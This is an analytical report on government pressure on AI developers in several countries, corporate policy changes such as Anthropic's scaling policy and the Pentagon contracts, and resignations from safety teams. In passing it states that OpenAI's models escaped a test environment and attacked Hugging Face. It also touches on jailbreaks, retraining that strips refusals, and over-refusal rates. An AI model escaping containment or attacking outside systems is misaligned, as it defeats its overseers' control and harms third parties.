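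Founders and investors protested that the advisory would cripple Indian startups. Chandrasekhar answered that it was meant for large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it. The ministry dropped the requirements for permission and the report, kept the language on bias and elections, and asked companies to label output that might be unreliable.

The episode is close to what American lawyers call jawboning. The advisory had no clear legal force, but the ministry tied it to rules that platforms must follow to keep their immunity for what users post. The ministry changed it within two weeks in response to industry complaints, without a court ruling. The advisory's effect on Gemini is hard to isolate. Google announced in March that it was restricting the chatbot's answers about the Indian election, but it had already planned such limits for elections worldwide.

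### Britain drops bias from its institute's agenda

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, about four months before the United States renamed its own. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

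The change came three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, so critics suspected that Britain was trying to please the Trump administration. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has produced evidence that the United States requested the change. A narrower agenda can also be reasonably defended. A small institute cannot study everything, other British regulators already enforce discrimination law, and few bodies outside the companies have the security clearances to test a model's knowledge of weapons.

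The institute's later work supports part of what Kyle said. It kept testing companies' models before release, as it did with Mythos 5.2, and in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 it reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also funded outside research on alignment. But it studied political persuasion too. That same month, its researchers and academic colleagues published a study in *Science* in which chatbots tried to change the political views of almost 77,000 British adults. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

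That study concerns manipulation by any side, which is easier for a government body to investigate than whether a particular model leans left. The drawback is that if the institute does not test for group bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants equally, the public has to rely more on academics and on the companies themselves. Britain imposed no duty on developers, but a company that wanted to cut its bias team could now point out that two governments had given the subject a lower priority.

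### Grok in Turkey and the European Union

In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies to Turkish users on X. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court blocked access to some of Grok's posts, including insults to Erdoğan and to Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

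Around the turn of 2026, users on X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so, and it often did. X limited the feature in mid-January after several governments objected. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok to Europe. The act requires very large platforms to identify and address "systemic risks", with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission wanted more safety work from X, and safety staff could cite the law when arguing for that work with managers.

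American officials object to the Act as censorship. When the Commission fined X €120 million under it in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month his department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the law, from entering the United States.

The complaint has some substance. The Act's systemic risks include negative effects on "civic discourse", a phrase that could cover much lawful argument. A company may also find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. There is evidence that models apply one country's speech limits to people in other countries, though it concerns harsher laws than Europe's. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran a test from Australia that gave ten models the same political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reported that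 American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictions of countries such as China and Saudi Arabia applied to people elsewhere.

But the censorship complaint fits the Grok investigation badly, because the investigation concerns fake nudes of real people rather than political opinions. Trump himself signed a law in May 2025 that makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. The December fine was also about misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not about refusing to delete anyone's views. The censorship charge is much stronger against Turkey, where insulting the president is illegal.

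Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of Vanderbilt University's Future of Free Speech research centre, accept part of the American case. The centre compared laws and company practices in six jurisdictions, including China, the EU and India, and ranked the United States as the most protective of speech by AI. They also warned that the administration's campaign against "woke AI" could end that lead.

The cases differ in what the government acted on and in what a company could do about it:

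| Government | Means | Target | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Tests and filing before release, then inspections | A model's training and all its public answers | The 2023 measures set out no appeal; suing an agency is possible under general law, but the courts answer to the Party |
| India | Advisory with an implied threat to immunity | Political answers and unreliable models | A challenge in the high courts; lobbying worked first |
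| Britain | Choice of research subjects | A public institute's agenda | None needed, as the change bound no company |
| Turkey | Criminal investigation and a blocking order | Particular posts | An objection to another judge, then the Constitutional Court |
| European Union | Investigation and possible fines | A platform's safeguards | A reply to the Commission's findings, then the EU courts |

The American rules on "unbiased AI" are less intrusive than China's, since they bind only suppliers to the government. Both countries make a model's political content a condition of market access, but China applies that condition to the whole public market and specifies the required answers in far more detail.

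### Do alignment methods give censors a toolkit?

China's safety teams use the same techniques as American ones. In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. They point out that nothing in the methods guarantees that the people using them have good intentions.

Other governments exert pressure through the stages at which a developer can control a model. Filtering the training text is expensive but the most thorough method, because a model cannot repeat material missing from that text unless someone supplies it later. Retraining a finished model costs less. The developer can choose raters who share its ideology or, if the model learns from a written constitution, rewrite that constitution. System prompts and output filters are the cheapest and least thorough methods.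 Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replace it with a refusal.

For the middle stage, Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. If those numbers are right, the regulator asks in practice for many times the minimums in the present published standard.

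The documents from China support the claim that alignment and censorship use the same tools, but it is less clear how much alignment research adds to a censor's power. A government that cares only about suppressing a subject can manage with poor tools. It can ban foreign models outright, as China does, or use a list of keywords, which needs no research. BaiChuan, which dates from 2023, when methods were cruder, had the highest refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study.

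China wants more than that, though, and its 5% limit on needless refusals is the best evidence for Ball and Hackemann's argument. A blunt filter irritates users and is easy to notice. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, the model refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A more precise classifier would have let the model give the advice while still blocking political content. Anthropic reduced needless blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 through the same kind of precision, which would also help a censor.

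The same methods can also remove restrictions. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that retraining makes relatively shallow changes that others can train away. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. The retrained version does little for people in China who use the official service.

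Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research, which someone who takes the danger more seriously might want, because an unaligned model can also help criminals or harm vulnerable users. They also discuss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's limits), which such a person might welcome as a safeguard for free speech. However, a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions about Tiananmen may also get it to answer questions about nerve agents.

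To separate misuse from ordinary safety work, one paper proposes calling alignment misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors. The first condition clearly covers China's political refusals and excludes a block on fake nudes of children. It does not clearly cover or exclude the American neutrality rule, which the paper also mentions as a case of political pressure on models.

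Ball and Hackemann propose disclosure to independent auditors, competition among many models, and public education. Disclosure helps least when the state is the censor. China, for example, has published its standard, and the refusals continue. Ball and Hackemann recognise this, so they also call for standard tests of suppression that outsiders can run without a developer's cooperation. These tests would cover countries besides China and go beyond the left-right scale.

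## How have the companies responded?

American developers have mostly accommodated the government since 2025, but they rarely cite government pressure as their reason. The evidence that pressure caused a change is therefore often reporters' judgment or timing alone. A company can also do opposite things at once, as Anthropic did in the last week of February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its best-known safety promise.

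| Date | Response | Who links it to government pressure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Inference from timing |
| February 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its guidelines for model behaviour | Inference from timing, which OpenAI disputes |
| March 2025 | Anthropic takes Biden-era commitments off its website | Inference from timing |
| April 2025 | Meta says it is correcting a left-wing lean in its models | Experts and reporters |
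| July 2025 | xAI tries to make Grok less "woke" | Nobody, since Musk was following his own views |
| August 2025 | Meta takes on Robby Starbuck as an adviser | Inference from timing |
| October 2025 | Anthropic defends its record to the White House | Reporters |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The company blames the political climate; some reporters suggest the Pentagon's ultimatum |
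| February and March 2026 | OpenAI accepts the Pentagon's terms, then amends them | The company |
| February and March 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms and sues | The company |

### New wording, new products and a new adviser

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office, Google rewrote its AI Principles. The 2018 version listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google had adopted it after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the new version, Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, testing and respect for international law. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

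Trump's return is not the only plausible cause of Google's change. Developers already wanted defence work while Biden was president. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its usage policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Pete Hegseth did not demand "any lawful use" from developers until almost a year after Google's change.

Later in February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, to emphasise intellectual freedom and neutrality on controversial subjects. A spokesperson denied that the company was trying to appease Trump. Around the beginning of March, Anthropic removed from its website several voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration, including one to research bias and discrimination. After TechCrunch reported the deletion, Anthropic said it still stood by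 the commitments. A company can delete a page and carry on with the work, so these edits are poor evidence that a safety team lost anything. But a public promise is useful to staff who are asking their managers to fund a bias evaluation.

Meta's change was more openly political. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* pointed out that researchers had spent years documenting how AI discriminates by race, gender and nationality, while Meta was concerned with political slant. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) said Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI. They may be right, though Meta's factual claim was mostly accurate, since most tests find that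 the models lean left.

It is less clear that Llama 4 itself improved. Meta said that the model refused under 2% of questions on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that its answers had about the same political lean as Grok's, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. Grok was an odd standard, since users in the Dartmouth and Stanford study found xAI's models more left-leaning than most. In Anthropic's later test of even-handedness, Llama 4 scored lowest and refused most often.

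In August 2025 Meta took on a new consultant, Robby Starbuck, an activist known for his campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He had sued the company in April, alleging that its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, KION reported. Under the settlement he works with Meta's Product Policy team on political bias and hallucinations (made-up facts), according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

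Meta had good reason to settle a claim like this under any government, although the timing, about two weeks after Trump's order on "woke AI", raises the suspicion of a political motive. It is harder to explain by the lawsuit alone why Meta gave him a role in its work on political slant. A false statement about one man does not show that a model leans left, and Meta could have corrected the error and compensated him without giving him that role.

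xAI had made opposition to "woke AI" a selling point well before the White House had a policy on it. In July 2025 Musk said he was "working on fixing" Grok's wokeness, FlowingData noted. That month xAI told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, then withdrew the instruction within days, after Grok had praised Hitler. The Pentagon still gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million the following week. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received agreements with the same ceiling, so xAI's politics brought it no visible advantage over them in that round.

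### Amodei's answer to David Sacks

A week after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He did not name Sacks and referred only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Sacks's post had prompted the statement. 404 Media agreed and thought Amodei mainly wanted to calm investors.

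Much of the reply lists ways Anthropic had cooperated with the administration. It had praised the AI Action Plan, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 and hired people from both parties. Amodei wrote that the company had opposed only one proposal in Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 to 1. He also answered the charge of regulatory capture, writing that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53, and that it had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

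Amodei rejected the claim that Anthropic's models were "uniquely" politically biased. He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude less biased than most major rivals, and the Dartmouth and Stanford study, in which users rated many other models as more slanted. Both studies support his point, but a model that leans less than its rivals is not necessarily neutral. He conceded that no model is fully balanced in every reply.

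Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up very little on policy. He still defended SB 53 and wanted to keep advanced American chips out of China. But he accepted that the government could reasonably ask about slant, and he described "political neutrality" as Anthropic's goal. Three weeks later Anthropic published its test of even-handedness. OpenAI had published its own test earlier in October. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt objected to the head of a company worth $183 billion having to reassure the administration about his chatbot's ideology.

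Amodei continued these efforts in Washington on 4 December, meeting administration officials and senators from both parties, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). He also began negotiating with Emil Michael that day over limits on Claude's military use. Anthropic's cooperation on most subjects did not protect it once it refused something the Pentagon wanted.

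### OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes"

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers for these terms, including for weapons development and battlefield operations. On 27 February 2026, hours after publicly backing Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own agreement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

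OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract reconciles the two mainly by tying the limits to existing rules. A model may not independently direct an autonomous weapon where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, whereas Anthropic had wanted its limit to apply regardless of the law. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen it. The published text supports OpenAI's claim most strongly for weapons, because it cites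 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its January 2023 date.

The surveillance clause originally barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording left room for monitoring with some constraints, and it did not mention data that the government can buy, such as location records from phone apps. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

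Altman admitted in a message quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The amendment is a real improvement, but the word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon some leeway. An analyst who uses a model to search foreigners' messages will also read what Americans wrote to them, and the Pentagon could call that unintentional.

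OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI has a good case on enforcement, because its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it controls and updates. Its engineers and safety researchers also have security clearances to help oversee the models' use. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

OpenAI's assurance about weapons is less convincing. The company argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because the models would have to run on the weapon itself. But a drone with a data connection could send images to a model in the cloud and act on the answer. OpenAI's filters would then have the problem that Anthropic's lawyer later described in court, which is that a model often cannot detect whether a human will review its output.

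The deal also undermines part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. On 2 March, the day of the amendment, Michael signed the memorandum warning that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during operations. Anthropic had no such access, but the Pentagon had just agreed to let OpenAI run and update filters on its own models. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, but it evidently did not consider a supplier's continuing control over a model unacceptable in itself.

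OpenAI attributed the deal partly to the government's dispute with Anthropic. It said it wanted to support the military and to "de-escalate" relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and told officials they should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to create a certain danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place or pause training and release until it did. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no promise to pause.

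Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the versions for GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons. The change affects safeguards it had yet to build. For instance, Anthropic previously had to be able to stop a hostile state from stealing a model before it could go beyond a certain level of capability. It now recommends that protection to the whole industry. If Anthropic reaches that level without the protection, it can continue, but it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress.

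In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Test results were ambiguous, so the company often could not say whether a model had crossed a danger line. Some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The third reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require similar precautions of everyone, but the federal government had instead prioritized competitiveness and growth.

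Anthropic therefore attributed the change partly to government inaction, not to any government demand. The Pentagon's ultimatum may also have played a part. Hegseth delivered it to Amodei on the day the new policy came out, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted the timing. A company facing the loss of federal business might want to look less rigid, and Anthropic could have felt that pressure well before the meeting, since the talks had been going badly for weeks.

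The evidence against a link is stronger. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the two matters were unrelated, and Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that a source told CNN the same. The company would probably deny a link either way, but other facts support the denial. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it "for about a year". Anthropic also published its first list of goals and first full Risk Report with the policy, and nobody could have written those after the meeting.

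The new policy also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift limits on how the military used existing models, while the promise to pause concerned the training and release of future ones. Two days later Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic had dropped the promise in order to please him.

Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed the next capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account suggests that a rule with such severe consequences made it harder for staff to report bad news, and that a weaker rule could make their reports more honest. But managers now have more freedom to act against those reports.

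Critics accept some of this but say that Anthropic had presented the promise as binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying so on more than a dozen occasions. Karnofsky had already accepted in his post that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The earlier text did contain an escape clause in case competitors failed to take equivalent precautions, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the new version at first but came to view it more favorably, mainly because they thought the Risk Reports and published goals made the company more open. The loss of the promise troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken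 their own policies without being as open.

### Why a company might do more than the law asks

On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and possibly other companies, urging each company to "fight this unconstitutional executive order" (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). He predicted that because the order's standard of neutrality was so vague, companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have a strong financial incentive to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration.

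No developer appears to have taken the advice in Markey's letter. Parts of the letter are weak. Markey called the claim that chatbots are biased "factually baseless", although most tests support some version of it. As evidence of a double standard, he quoted Grok's statement that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, but chatbots are not a reliable source of information about their own training.

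His point about incentives is much better. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from federal agencies, and its managers think keeping a particular fairness correction carries a 5% risk of losing that business. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If the correction is worth only $1 million to the company in better products and fewer complaints, managers will drop it, even if a court would have found it lawful. A clear rule could bring the risk close to zero for a company that obeyed it, but under a vague rule the company has to guess what is allowed.

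Changing a system prompt is also far cheaper than a lawsuit, and officials can give or withhold many favours besides contracts, including export licences, merger approvals and data centre permits. But a company may also change its product for ordinary commercial reasons. Conservatives are customers, and a model that refuses fewer political questions may sell better, so an outsider can rarely prove that a company like Meta was complying in advance.

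### When rivals accept

A refusal is most effective when the buyer has no other supplier. If all four developers had rejected "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would have had to accept limits, use weaker models or try to compel supply. Once one of them agreed, the Pentagon could replace the others. A company that still refused would lose the business without preventing the use it objected to, and its staff would find it harder to argue that the loss was worthwhile. The company also looks unreasonable when its rivals have accepted. Hegseth drew this comparison when he told Amodei that no other vendor had raised such concerns.

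Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. The public argument over surveillance led many people to examine OpenAI's contract closely, and OpenAI tightened the wording within three days. OpenAI would probably have kept the first version if the dispute had been quieter.

Companies could refuse government demands together, but American competition law makes that risky. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. A joint refusal over surveillance would not be about price, so a court might treat it differently, but few corporate lawyers would advise taking that risk. Rivals are much freer to petition a court or Congress together.

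In April 2026, four trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). They objected that the Pentagon had turned an ordinary disagreement over contract terms into a finding about national security, and had skipped steps that Congress requires, including 30 days' notice. None of their main arguments depended on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Many of their members use Claude in products they sell to the government, and had spent weeks studying social media posts to work out whether they had to rebuild those products. The associations warned that technology companies would reconsider whether federal work was worth the risk.

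An association lets companies oppose the government without each doing so under its own name. But the members risked little by filing a brief, and the associations did not ask them to reject the Pentagon's terms. Individual employees at rival companies also supported Anthropic, some more openly than their employers did.

Anthropic had used the argument about rivals to justify dropping the pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two days after the new policy came out, the company refused the Pentagon on its own, even though it knew competitors might accept. What Anthropic stood to lose in each case explains much of the difference. A long pause could have left it with outdated models and little influence over how others built AI, while refusing two military uses put at risk a $200 million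 agreement and, as Anthropic learned the next day, the rest of its federal business.

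## Have internal safety teams lost independence?

Government pressure has changed the contract terms on which some companies supply AI to the military, and at least one safety researcher resigned over the change. There is much less evidence that it has changed the daily work of safety teams. Companies were closing and merging them before the campaign against "woke AI" began, and commercial motives explain the reorganisations since then at least as well as government pressure does.

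### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence would help to show that a government, and not the market or a reorganisation, changed a team's work:

- Timing: the change follows a particular demand and affects the work that officials objected to.
- Stated reasons: people who made the decision, or lived with it, attribute it to the government.
- Documents: an email, memo or contract shows managers responding to the demand.
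- Comparison: similar companies that faced no such demand did not make the same change.

Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because since 2025 developers have also been racing each other, raising enormous sums and preparing to sell shares. Stated reasons are better evidence, though a company rarely admits to giving in and a former employee may have grievances. Documents are the best evidence, but they mostly come out in lawsuits. For example, the emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael are public only because Anthropic sued.

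Comparing developers that are more and less exposed to government pressure can separate the effect of that pressure from industry-wide changes. Suppose ten developers each publish 20 papers on group bias in one year. The next year, the five with large federal contracts publish 12 each, and the five without publish 15. An industry-wide cause probably explains a fall of five papers per developer, and the contracts might explain the other three. In practice, developers that faced no pressure are hard to find. Every large American developer needs something from the federal government, even if only export licences, and Chinese developers answer to their own government.

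### Teams that companies closed or merged

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. The company was then hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. The Biden administration favoured work on bias, so a wish to please Washington would not explain the closure.

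OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike criticized managers and commercial priorities, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

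These closures all came before the campaign that began in 2025, so it cannot have caused them. They provide a baseline for how readily managers disband safety teams when no official has asked them to.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The reorganisation was the second in less than two years to make OpenAI's safety organisation report to a research leader.

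A reasonable argument for the merger is that safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can find faults while they are still easy to fix. But a leader responsible for both research and safety has to weigh a delay against her own research goals, and may learn of problems before anyone with less at stake does.

A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree on much of the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree over whether this still amounts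 to a team. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together, which matters if, say, a model's hacking skills make its knowledge of biology more dangerous.

OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The timing also makes government pressure a less likely cause. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an official pressing the company that month would more likely have asked for stronger controls. OpenAI had also dissolved two safety teams in 2024, when the US president supported such work, so the company's own habits are the simpler explanation.

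Even CAISI, the government's testing body, has had trouble keeping its leaders. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. Without a stated reason, Fall's resignation is not evidence of anything in particular.

### Staff who resigned

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, while the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. In a letter to colleagues, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name the government as the source. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI over its commercial decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

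The resignations that followed the Pentagon's agreements are easier to explain because the employees gave their reasons. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics staff, resigned in March 2026, days after the company accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as writing that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She mainly objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear.

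Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the most relevant case because he was a safety researcher and described what he tried before resigning. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts spending months trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon deal without firm limits. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated his framework, and Google then quietly signed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, maintained that its AI principles had not changed.

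In *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that about 600 Google employees had opposed it. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

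Turner's account is good evidence that a safety researcher could not influence this decision. However, he wrote the framework in his own time, so Google did not overrule an official finding by its safety team. The account is weaker evidence that Google gave in to a threat, because the company had dropped its pledge on weapons more than a year earlier and may simply have wanted the business. Managers who had watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic had a reason to sign even if they did not want the business, and no public document shows which reason mattered more.

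Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, left in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with a "wave" of researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Resignations over that fear don't measure government pressure. American policy was only part of Liguori's reason for leaving, since her doubts began with Google's contract with Israel.

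The table grades each case by how well the evidence supports government pressure as the cause:

| Date | Case | Stated reason | Rival explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft closes its ethics and society team | Company-wide layoffs | Haste to ship OpenAI's models | None, as it predates the campaign |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | The work moves to other groups | Products took priority, as Leike said | None, as it predates the campaign |
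| February 2026 | Anthropic's head of safeguards research resigns | A world in peril, and pressure on values | Personal and commercial reasons | Weak: timing only |
| March 2026 | Kalinowski leaves OpenAI | Too little deliberation over the Pentagon deal | OpenAI wanted the contract | Strong for her motive, but she was not safety staff |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts safety under research | New combined leadership | A habit of reorganising | None |
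| July 2026 | CAISI's head resigns | None given | Unknown | None |
| July 2026 | Turner leaves Google DeepMind | The Pentagon deal lacked safeguards | Google wanted the contract | Strong for his motive, moderate for Google's |
| July 2026 | OpenAI splits up Preparedness work | Streamlining, though OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Preparation for a share sale | None |
| October 2026 | Liguori leaves Google DeepMind | Military contracts with two governments | Doubts that predate the Pentagon deal | Strong for her motive, but she was not safety staff |

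### Research on bias and fairness

The campaign against "woke AI" targeted bias research more directly than work on catastrophic risk, so its effects should be clearest there. The most definite effect is on university research, outside the companies. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, naming diversity, equity and inclusion and misinformation among the affected subjects. This case meets most of the standard, because the government made the decision itself and gave its reason in writing. The cancellations could later affect companies, which hire from university laboratories and use their tests.

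OpenAI appears to have added tests for political bias without abandoning its tests for group bias. In October 2024 it published a study of whether ChatGPT treated users differently when their names suggested a particular sex or race. A year later, it published its test for political slant. These publications suggest a change of emphasis, but two are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI also ran a standard test for group bias on GPT-5 in August 2025.

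A count of each company's publications on the two subjects, year by year, would be much better evidence if somebody read the papers. Staff who expect trouble over the word "fairness" may call the same experiment "reliability across users", and a keyword search would then record a decline that had not happened. A real decline could also go unnoticed if a company kept a section on bias in every system card but gave the staff behind it less time and fewer questions to pursue.

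### Has anyone been chilled?

A chilling effect is hard to document because it consists of things people do not say, and those frightened into silence are unlikely to give evidence about it. The researcher who told WIRED about the new wording of the federal institute's research agreement in 2025 asked for anonymity, fearing reprisal, while Stella Biderman of Eleuther discussed the new wording under her own name. Two people are too few to show how common the fear was among the institute's partners.

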